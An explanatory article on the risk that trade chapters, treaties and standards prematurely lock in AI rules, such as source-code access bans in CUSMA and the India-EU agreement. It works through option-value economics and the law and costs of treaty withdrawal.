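# Premature lock-in of AI governance through international commitments that are hard to leave

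## What it means to lock in AI rules by international commitment

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through their own laws, but their promises to other governments limit what those laws can contain. A few of these promises are in treaties about AI, and many more are in trade agreements, investment treaties and technical standards, some of them older than the AI systems they now affect. Premature lock-in is the risk that such promises fix the rules for AI before anyone understands its effects well, and that governments later find the rules too hard to change.

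Canada shows how this can happen. It has no AI statute. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the minister for AI has confirmed that it will not return in its previous form, according to the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026). If Parliament now wanted a regulator to test AI systems before companies could sell them, and the tests involved reading the code, a trade agreement with the United States and Mexico may forbid it. The three governments signed that agreement (CUSMA to Canadians, USMCA to Americans) on November 30, 2018, and Canada's Parliament wrote it into domestic law through *Bill C-4* (2020).

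Article 19.16 of the agreement bars each government from requiring access to source code or algorithms as a condition of sale. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes an exception "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". It is not yet clear whether routine testing of every new product counts as a specific inspection. A speaker in Canada's Parliament called the language new and untested (openparliament.ca). *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes similar uncertainty for the UK, which it suggests could narrow the scope of AI audits.

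According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, internal European Commission documents indicate that a digital trade agreement led the European Union to narrow the access to source code that its planned AI rules would give authorities and outside auditors. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

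### Binding, hard to change and wrong

A *premature commitment* is a binding promise that a government makes before it has information that would probably have changed what it promised. Article 19.16 is a plausible example. According to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, a guide for trade-compliance staff, AI governance did not exist in its present form when negotiators drafted the chapter. But even if governments had known everything about the AI systems of 2026, they might still have wanted to stop foreign regulators from demanding their companies' code. An early promise is not always premature. A promise to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons comes before most of the evidence about military AI, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make a government regret it.

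*Lock-in* occurs when a rule stays in place because changing it is too burdensome, even after most parties would prefer another. People who use the word loosely tend to drop the last condition. If Canada alone disliked Article 19.16, that would not be lock-in, because agreements are meant to hold one party to a bargain that the others still want. *Exit cost* is the whole burden a state takes on by leaving a commitment: legal liability, lost market access, damage to its reputation and the work of replacing the commitment.

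Whether a rule is binding, whether it is hard to change and whether it is wrong are separate questions, which people who worry about lock-in often confuse. The free trade agreement between India and the EU, which includes a source code clause, is already hard to change but not yet binding. The two sides finished negotiating on January 27, 2026. They expect to sign in December, and the agreement should take effect by mid-2027 if the European Parliament consents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026). The text is not binding until both sides have completed their internal procedures, as the European Commission notes in *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026). But a government that reopened one article now would invite the other side to reopen the articles it dislikes.

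Readers disagree about what the clause forbids, and whether it is wrong depends on the answer. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that Indian regulators would get access to code only once a case was under way, and so could not routinely audit risky AI systems before companies deploy them. The draft that India's Ministry of Commerce published as *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026) gives regulators more room than that. They could require code for inspection or examination to secure compliance with their laws, even as a condition of sale, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the legitimate aims. Under that text, a regulator with a clear domestic law on AI testing would have a decent argument for auditing systems before deployment.

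Governments often make rules hard to change on purpose. An exporter will build a factory because of a low tariff only if the tariff is likely to stay low. India and the EU, for example, agreed to lock in commitments against new import and export restrictions beyond World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, ThePrint reported. A rule that is hard to change becomes a problem if it is wrong, and with AI nobody can be sure at the time of signing which rules will turn out to be wrong.

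### Why states stay in agreements they are free to leave

Canada can withdraw from CUSMA on six months' notice, but it cannot withdraw from Article 19.16 alone. Leaving CUSMA would also end Canada's preferential access to the United States, which buys most of its exports. Trade agreements bundle commitments this way on purpose. Digital trade is one of twenty chapters in the agreement between India and the EU, and ThePrint reports the EU's estimate that the whole agreement will save European companies 4 billion euros in duties. If the EU came to regret the source code clause, it would have to weigh that clause against the benefits of the rest of the agreement.

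A state that leaves an agreement also stays liable for breaches it committed before its obligations ended. Its next treaty partner may ask for more or offer less because it left. Its officials have to rewrite the customs procedures and domestic laws that were based on the agreement. Companies that profit from a rule will also defend it. In a July 2026 letter, US lawmakers told the US Trade Representative that technology lobbyists were using a scheduled review of USMCA to seek stronger protection for algorithms and source code against regulators (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

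Reopening an agreement is harder for some countries than for others. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to renew USMCA in its current form, which, according to ICPA, triggers annual reviews through 2036. A country with a very large market can reopen an agreement fairly easily because its partners need the agreement more than it does. Canada enters the same talks with no binding rules of its own to defend, according to Policy Options. Reopening an agreement also doesn't guarantee looser rules, since the review could extend Article 19.16 as easily as remove it.

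### The Collingridge dilemma

It is also dangerous for a government to respond to these drawbacks by signing nothing until it understands AI better. The standard argument for this comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge wrote that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about its present or future harms and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold together, because nobody knows enough to justify change while it is still easy, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

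Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it had no way to foresee smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become difficult, because other technologies grow up around a successful one and have to change with it. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a talk on AI and international law, restates the dilemma as an information problem followed by a power problem. Maas adds that governance itself can become difficult to change once regulators settle on certain issues and ways of framing them.

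The dilemma supports caution about treaties. A government that signs early does so before it understands the technology, and the treaty soon becomes hard to change because firms and ministries plan around it. Maas lists cases in which international lawyers "jump the gun" on a technology. They debated a treaty for the centre of the Earth in the 1950s and a global regime for weather control in the 1960s and 1970s. The 1982 law of the sea convention included detailed provisions on deep seabed mining.

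The same dilemma is also a reason to act early, because the technology and the interests behind it become more entrenched while governments wait. Maas's main example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Maas blames its failure for decades of delay in governing nuclear weapons. That claim is hard to check because nobody can say how the plan would have worked. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a different reason to act early: some deals that benefit everyone are possible only while all sides are unsure how things will turn out. Insurance is a familiar example. Similarly, two countries that do not know which of them will lead in AI might agree to share the gains, but once one pulls ahead, it will probably lose interest.

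Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring *corrigible* decisions, meaning decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. For a treaty, that would favour short commitments and easy amendment. Collingridge also conceded that flexibility is expensive, and Croy adds that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. A government therefore has to decide how much flexibility to buy without knowing what it will cost. Flexibility also makes a treaty less credible, because other states can't rely on a promise that can be dropped without consequence.

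Croy concludes that ignorance comes in degrees. Electric cars were new in 1990, but engineers and officials could forecast their effects far better than anyone could forecast the effects of the car in 1908. This matters for AI because a single treaty clause may cover very different systems. Regulators have a fair idea of what to look for in software that scores loan applicants, but they know much less about systems more capable than any now on sale. A commitment that covers both could be well timed for the lending software and premature for the more capable systems.

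### Lock-in in writing on the long-term future

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something far more lasting. Their scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition available but finds the term awkward, because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. He also wants to cover cases in which the people in power could change course but never do. In one scenario, a dominant power builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, stores copies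 in several places, and reloads the original to check that later versions have kept to the goal. If two countries could each verify that all military and police AI on both sides obeyed a treaty, they could bind themselves to it by the same method, perhaps indefinitely.

Lock-in by ordinary treaty is much weaker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives examples of treaties that ended even though they had no end date. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. In 1994, the agreement that founded the WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. The new agreement kept the old rules, however, so the end of a treaty does not always free states from its rules.

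Some proposals for AI fall between these extremes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes schemes in which the signatories jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding a key. A state that announced its withdrawal from such a scheme could still be unable to run its data centres.

### The instruments

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Some treaties deal with AI directly, such as the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. A trade chapter is part of a larger treaty on commerce, and the chapters that matter most for AI are usually titled "digital trade". An investment treaty protects foreign companies' assets from unfair treatment by the host government. It can accompany a trade deal. For example, India and the EU are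 also working on an investment protection pact, according to Hindustan Times' *India-EU FTA to be signed in Dec* (2026). A technical standard specifies, for instance, how a company should test a product or document its risks. It starts out voluntary but can become difficult to abandon once laws and contracts rely on it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | How it binds | How a state gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
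| Treaty | Governments, usually with approval from their parliaments | As a legal duty to the other parties, often with weak enforcement | By giving notice under a withdrawal clause; without such a clause, usually by agreement with the other parties |
| Trade chapter | Trade ministries, as part of a wider agreement | The other side can bring a dispute and, if it wins, withdraw trade benefits | By renegotiating the chapter or leaving the whole agreement |
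| Investment treaty | Usually two governments | Foreign investors can often claim compensation before a tribunal | By ending the treaty, though existing investments may keep their protection for years |
| Technical standard | Expert committees, with many members from industry, at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Through laws, contracts or trade rules that refer to it | By changing the law that refers to it, or persuading the committee to revise it |

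## When waiting is worth more than committing

Collingridge advised keeping options open but left governments to work out how much an open option is worth. Economists began to address that question in 1974 by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop a natural area if it could not undo the development later. Claude Henry published a similar result about investment that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

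Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. Someone must preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. In the first period nobody knows how much the land will be worth in either condition, but everybody finds out at the start of the second. A conventional analyst would take the average value of each use and choose the higher. That undervalues preservation, because whoever preserves the land can still develop it after the news arrives, while whoever develops it has no choice left to make. Fisher writes the missing amount as:

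option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E stands for the average over the possible futures. E[max(P, D)] is what people can expect if they learn first and choose afterwards. If they choose first, they can expect only max(E[P], E[D]). The difference is never negative, since information does not make a free choice worse on average. *Option value* is therefore what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, and it exists even for people who do not mind taking risks. (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to separate it from an older idea that did depend on risk aversion.)

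According to the OECD, option value arises when the benefits or costs are uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. It also arises, but is smaller, when the choice is merely expensive to reverse. Information about land is useless to someone who has already built on it, and Fisher notes that postponing gains nothing if no information is coming.

An irreversible choice can still be the right one. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann quote the line in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had disputed that option value was always positive. They answered that Freeman had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. But they agreed with him that nobody can estimate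 option value separately and add it to the other benefits. It comes out of a proper comparison between acting now and acting later, so an official who has made that comparison for an AI treaty should not count "flexibility" again as a reason to wait.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same idea by studying business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds today can expect a profit of $600. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, can expect about $773 in today's money. The right to postpone is worth the difference, $173. Fisher shows that this value is the same as the option value of the land.

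According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) applies this approach to legislation. Lawmakers cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out badly, are often unsure of a law's benefits, and can usually pass it later. International commitments fit this description even better, because a parliament can repeal an ordinary law it regrets but also has to deal with the other parties if it regrets a treaty.

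### A commitment with an exit cost

Suppose a government can promise its trading partners not to demand source code from their companies. If the risks of AI prove low, the promise is worth +10, because trade grows and regulators never need the code. If the risks prove high, the promise is worth −30, because regulators need the code and cannot get it. The probability that the risks are low is 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.

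If the government can never leave, the promise is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. This is positive, so signing passes a conventional cost-benefit test. But a government that waited until it knew the risks would sign only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, minus the loss from delay, *d*. Waiting is better if *d* is less than 6, the option value in Fisher's formula.

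Now suppose the government can leave at an exit cost of *K*. If the risks prove high, it will either stay and lose 30 or leave and lose *K*, whichever loss is smaller. Binding now is then worth 8 − 0.2 × min(30, *K*), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Waiting is still worth 8 − *d*, so it is better when *d* is less than 0.2 × min(30, *K*).

| Exit cost (*K*) | Value of binding now | Waiting is better if delay costs less than |
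|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0, so waiting never wins |
| 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 or more | 2 | 6 |

A low exit cost can provide most of the benefit of waiting. In this example, flexibility is worth 6, however the government gets it. When leaving costs 5, the right to leave provides 5 of the 6, and waiting could add only 1. A government that worries about committing too early can therefore bargain over the terms of exit instead of refusing to sign. But too small a reduction in the exit cost may achieve nothing. If a negotiator lowers it from 60 to 40, the government would still rather suffer the loss of 30 than leave, so binding now is still worth 2.

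A promise that is easy to leave is also less credible. Suppose that exporters invest less because the government would lose only 5 by leaving, so the gain in the good case falls below 10. The government would still prefer these terms to a promise it could never leave, as long as the gain stayed above 3.75. That threshold is well below 10, but it would be much closer to 10 if the loss in the bad case were smaller. A partner might also refuse to sign an agreement that is easy to leave.

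The gain of 10 does not affect the condition for waiting, because doubling it would add 8 to the value of both binding now and waiting. Bernanke later called this the "bad news principle": the value of waiting depends only on the outcome that the investor would regret. Supporters who stress how much an agreement could bring are giving a reason to hurry only if a larger gain also means losing more with each year of delay, as it often will.

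Whether to wait depends heavily on the chance of regret. If the probability of high risks were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a government with no practical exit should wait only if the loss from delay were less than 1.5. Officials who agree on everything else about a treaty could therefore reasonably disagree about when to sign it if they estimate this probability differently.

The same arithmetic applies to a treaty that restricts AI, with the outcomes reversed. Its parties would regret it if the risks proved low, because they would have given up useful technology for nothing.

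### Lasting harm from having no rule

The original land problem has only one irreversible choice, and doing nothing is safe. Regulation is rarely like that. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and some of the damage they do is permanent. A government that acts early avoids that damage, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

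The values of waiting and acting now can be close. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagines a policy that costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether this figure has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely. On a conventional calculation, the government should act today because the net benefit is $0.5 billion. But if it waits ten years and acts only if the figure has risen, it saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and allows $1.243 billion in extra expected damage, so waiting is worth $0.087 billion more than acting today.

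Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Better choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $0.087 billion |
| The pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $0.162 billion |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it | Act now | $0.098 billion |
| Damage per ton will be $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $0.506 billion |

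More lasting damage and a policy that is cheap to undo both favour acting now. Greater uncertainty around the same average favours waiting. Cost recovery has a threshold, as the exit cost did. If the government could recover less than 62.5% of what it spent, it would keep the policy even after good news, so the right to reverse it would be worth nothing. Recovering money already spent is not quite the same as paying less to leave a treaty, but both reduce the loss from an early mistake.

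*Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) reports that formulas in the published versions of both papers (2000 and 2002) were incorrect. The error concerns the harder problem in which a government can act at any moment. The example above has only two dates, and readers can check its arithmetic by hand.

Lasting harm can reverse the answer in the AI example too. Suppose the agreement on source code also commits the parties to warn one another at once about dangerous AI accidents. Delay costs 0.5 in lost trade and carries a 10% chance of an accident that an early warning would have prevented, with permanent damage of 40. The expected loss from delay rises to 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so waiting is worth 3.5. If leaving costs 5, binding now is worth 7, which is clearly better. If leaving costs 30 or more, binding now is worth only 2, and the government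 should still wait. But if the chance of the accident is 20%, waiting is worth −0.5, and the government should sign even an agreement it can never leave.

Harm counts against waiting only if the commitment would prevent it. A promise to keep regulators away from source code prevents no accidents by itself, so the dangers of AI are not a reason to sign it quickly. Harm that a government could prevent through its own laws does not count either, because it can pass those laws while it waits. The case for early international commitment is strongest where countries cannot protect themselves separately, for example if an accident in one country would spread to others.

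A government cannot tell from theory alone which irreversibility is larger. Pindyck cites the economist Charles Kolstad, who studied a pollutant that never disappears. Faster learning was a reason to pollute less at the start if controls involved no sunk cost, but it could be a reason to pollute either more or less if part of the cost was sunk. In related work, Kolstad found that temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones. For AI, that result would favour agreements that expire unless the parties renew them, at least where a temporary agreement can prevent the same harm as a permanent one.

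### Whether these assumptions hold for AI

In the example, the government learns how dangerous AI is before it suffers the consequences, which may be too optimistic. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. For AI, either waiting or early action could be better, depending on the harm. Regulators can learn about unfair lending software from complaints and correct it case by case, but they might not get a similar series of small warnings before a much more capable system fails seriously.

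Officials who met in 2026 for the first review of the USMCA trade agreement knew far more about AI than its negotiators did in 2018, but another eight years might not resolve the remaining uncertainty. Pindyck doubts that uncertainty about problems such as global warming gets resolved at all, and instead describes estimates that keep being revised. AI looks similar because companies keep replacing the systems that researchers have studied.

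Waiting is worth less if it might not reveal a high risk. Suppose that when the risk is high, delay would reveal it only half the time. If no warning came, the government would sign, and it would sometimes regret that. The largest loss it should accept in exchange for the delay then halves, from 6 to 3 if it can never leave and from 1 to 0.5 if leaving means losing 5.

Learning may also depend on having rules. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent learning*, where information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from *dependent learning*, where only development produces it. In their example of dependent learning, a company has to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some action. In the AI example, a government that could learn only by signing would gain nothing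 from waiting, since it would face the same gamble later and incur *d* as well.

Some information about AI becomes available only if rules require it. Companies have little reason to publish what they know about accidents and failed tests unless they have a duty to report it. But a government can usually impose that duty by domestic law. Fisher and Hanemann made a similar point about developing land, where most of the uncertainty concerned environmental damage, which biologists could study without anyone building anything. Learning therefore depends on a treaty mainly when the information is in other countries whose governments will share it only under an agreement.

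A commitment can also make it harder to learn about risks, as clauses that restrict regulators' access to source code might. A low exit cost helps only if the government notices that it ought to leave. Suppose that leaving costs 5, but such a clause gives regulators only an even chance of discovering a high risk. When they miss it, the country suffers the full loss of 30. Binding now is then worth 4.5 instead of 7, and waiting is better if delay costs less than 3.5, provided that regulators who keep their access would discover the risk. This objection to such clauses is stronger than the general one that AI is uncertain, because it applies even to an agreement that is easy to leave.

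A middle course between signing everything and signing nothing is to make a small commitment and learn from it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies this choice for companies adopting AI. A company that deploys at once pays an irreversible cost, while one that waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business. A pilot costs something, but it provides that information and leaves the larger decision open. Pindyck's pollution example gives some support to small first steps. When the government can choose how much to cut, waiting is worth $0.068 billion more than acting now if the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, but acting now is worth $0.076 billion more if it costs $1,000. An agreement to exchange accident reports might be a similarly easy first step.

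Companies keep deploying AI while governments run pilots. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Wider use risks spreading a dangerous technology irreversibly, and waiting delays its benefits. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how fast use can grow, which regulators adjust as they learn. Their model treats the spread of the technology as irreversible, not the signing of a rule. A government that delays regulation to keep its own options open may therefore let companies make irreversible choices that affect everyone.

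The example also covers only one government's gains and losses, but the parties to a real agreement often want different things. Suppose the other party is home to the AI companies and gains 10 from the promise whether the risks prove high or low, because any harm falls on customers abroad. It has nothing to gain from waiting and wants the exit cost to be as high as possible. If the risks then prove high, only one side will want to change the text. The agreement would be a premature commitment for the importing country, but not lock-in. Advice to wait should therefore specify which country it is for.

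Finally, the value of waiting depends on whether the agreement will still be available later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier work that a later decision counts as an option only if the right to make it is credible. A country that turns down an agreement seldom has any right to the same terms in five years. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action later could achieve similar benefits at similarly low risk. The answer can easily decide whether to wait. If leaving costs 5, committing now is better once the chance of losing the offer exceeds one in eight, even if delay has no other downside. If the government could never leave, the threshold rises to three in four.

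A country that passes up a standard trade clause can usually agree to one later. India settled its source code clause more than seven years after Canada signed one. India may have gained by waiting, since its draft appears to give regulators more discretion, though it was negotiating with a different partner. An agreement between two countries to share the gains from AI is much less likely to still be possible after a delay, because it depends on neither country knowing which will take the lead.

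## How states leave treaties and what it costs them

A government that can leave an agreement without much harm to itself has little reason to delay signing it. The harm from leaving depends partly on law, most of it in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and partly on how other governments and foreign investors respond.

### The legal ways out

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty only by following that treaty's own terms or the Convention's rules. Article 54 lets it leave through the treaty's exit clause, or at any time if all the other parties consent. According to Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), a state that announces its departure without following the rules remains a party, and breaks the treaty if it stops complying. The treaty applies in full during the *notice period*, the time between the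 announcement and the end of the state's obligations. The state can take back its notice before the period ends, so it can threaten to leave, bargain for some months and then stay.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause on its own only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The drafters disagreed about which treaties imply such a right. Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer who reported to them in 1963, thought that states could leave trade treaties, alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but not peace, disarmament or boundary treaties. An AI treaty on exchanging test results looks like technical cooperation, while one that caps the computing power used to train AI looks more like disarmament.

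In 1971, Senegal renounced two 1958 conventions on coastal waters and fishing, neither of which had an exit clause, complaining that they favoured rich, well-equipped countries. Britain replied that Senegal had no right to leave unilaterally. North Korea had no more success in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretary-General took the view that it needed every other party's consent, and Denmark refused. Three years later, North Korea submitted an overdue report to the committee that monitors the covenant. The United States, by contrast, left a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, even though the protocol had no exit clause and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would have required a year's notice.

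A state normally has to leave the whole treaty. Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal from a single part only if the treaty provides for it or the other parties agree. A government that dislikes one clause would therefore usually prefer to amend it, but that requires the agreement of other governments. Unless the treaty sets a different rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If 39 of 40 parties agree to let regulators demand source code, the fortieth can still hold the others to the old rule in their dealings with it, and so obstruct a reform they all want. A government can leave just by sending a letter, but it then loses everything in the treaty that it wanted to keep. Lock-in can arise this way without anyone planning it.

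### When circumstances change

Governments that regret an early promise about AI might argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations that remain, and the state must not have caused it by breaching an international obligation to another party.

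A government that cited changed circumstances to leave a treaty promise not to demand source code would probably fail. Advances in AI may make the promise much more harmful, but the government's obligation is still only to refrain from asking for code. It could reply that the promise now covers far more products and more dangerous ones. That argument has some force, but the government would also have to show that nobody foresaw the change. Hungary failed on this point in 1997, when it asked the International Court of Justice to approve its exit from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. The court held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. Progress in AI is even easier to foresee. If negotiators write into a treaty that the technology is changing fast, they make it harder for any party to claim surprise later.

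Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to a treaty limiting AI development if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would surely foresee that possibility, so writing an exit clause for it would be safer than relying on Article 62.

The procedure is also slow. A state that relies on Article 62 must notify the others and, except in urgent cases, give them at least three months to object. If one objects and they cannot settle the matter within a year, either side can start conciliation. A state that learns of the change and carries on as before can lose the right to rely on it, which could happen to a government that spends several years gathering evidence about AI risks.

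### How often states leave

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume. In a count first published in 2005, Helfer found 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties, out of 5,416 such treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals came from only 191 of the treaties (3.5%), an average of about eight per treaty. States left older treaties more often than recent ones.

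Averell Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compiled a dataset of 2,579 multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times, or about once for every 52 ratifications. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, write that withdrawal from an international organization is often a state's last attempt to win changes it could not get from inside. Their brief for United Nations University counts 488 exits since 1914. Exits have not become more common, and many countries that left later returned.

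These counts don't show whether states stay in treaties because they are satisfied or because leaving would harm them too much, since few would leave in either case.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties. Nearly all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. Finke proposes four months for an AI treaty, which would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that could be compared.

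Helfer (2012), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, also reports from the same study that notice periods were longer in treaties that had to deal with an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Waiting periods, during which no party may give notice, were longer where governments wanted to bind themselves or their successors to a policy. Negotiators therefore seem to choose exit terms with some care. However, most of the treaties in the sample have only two parties, so the results may not hold for large multilateral treaties.

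### What leaving does to a state's relations

Schmidt gives the best evidence that other governments penalise a state for leaving. Schmidt examines 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty and the other parties stayed, and counts how many of the leaver's other treaties each country joined before and after the exit. Over the seven years from the exit, countries that belonged to the abandoned treaty joined 7.9% fewer of those treaties than similar countries outside it. For an average treaty with about 25 members, this means 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders did not change their behaviour. If leaving ruined a state's general reputation, we would expect them to react too, since every government could see the exit.

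The study's design is fairly strong for a question that can't be tested by experiment. Schmidt matched treaty members with non-members that had similar trade and a similar history of cooperation with the departing state. Moving the date of each exit two years earlier produced no effect, which makes it less likely that relations had already worsened before the exit. But the measure gives a fisheries protocol the same weight as a defence pact. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture, such as how much they valued the treaty. The study excludes bilateral treaties, which contain many of the commitments that matter for AI.

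The 7.9% figure also covers only states that chose to leave, and they probably expected to lose little. A state that stayed because it feared the consequences might have lost more by leaving, so the figure is a poor guide for a country that feels trapped. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human rights treaties did not. A country that left a trade agreement over its AI rules might therefore find other negotiations harder.

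A good reputation can make it easier to leave a treaty. In a study of 473 investment treaties, Wu (2024) found that countries with better performance ratings were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when doing so posed a longer-term threat to investment relations. Wu argues that these countries use exit as bargaining leverage. This is a correlation, and well-rated countries may simply need investment treaties less.

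Few studies estimate in money what a state loses by leaving a treaty. Economists have studied Britain's exit from the European Union most closely, and the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that it will lower productivity by 4% in the long run. Such estimates depend on models because nobody can observe how Britain would have done if it had stayed. EU membership also covers much more than an ordinary trade agreement, so the figure is useful as evidence that losing market access can be expensive, but less useful for predicting the cost of other exits.

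### Missiles, nuclear weapons and climate

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the other side could not overrule that judgement. President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never come into force. The United States suffered little immediate harm, and it had signed a new arms treaty with Russia only weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The long-term harm is harder to judge. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and described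 them as a response to the withdrawal, although Russia might have built them anyway.

North Korea used a similar clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. On January 10, 2003, North Korea declared that it would be out the next day because it had only one day of notice left to serve. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. Those sanctions were a response to the weapon, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a state that only leaves a treaty. The dispute over notice gave other governments a legal reason to treat North Korea as still bound, but it did not stop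 the country from building the bomb.

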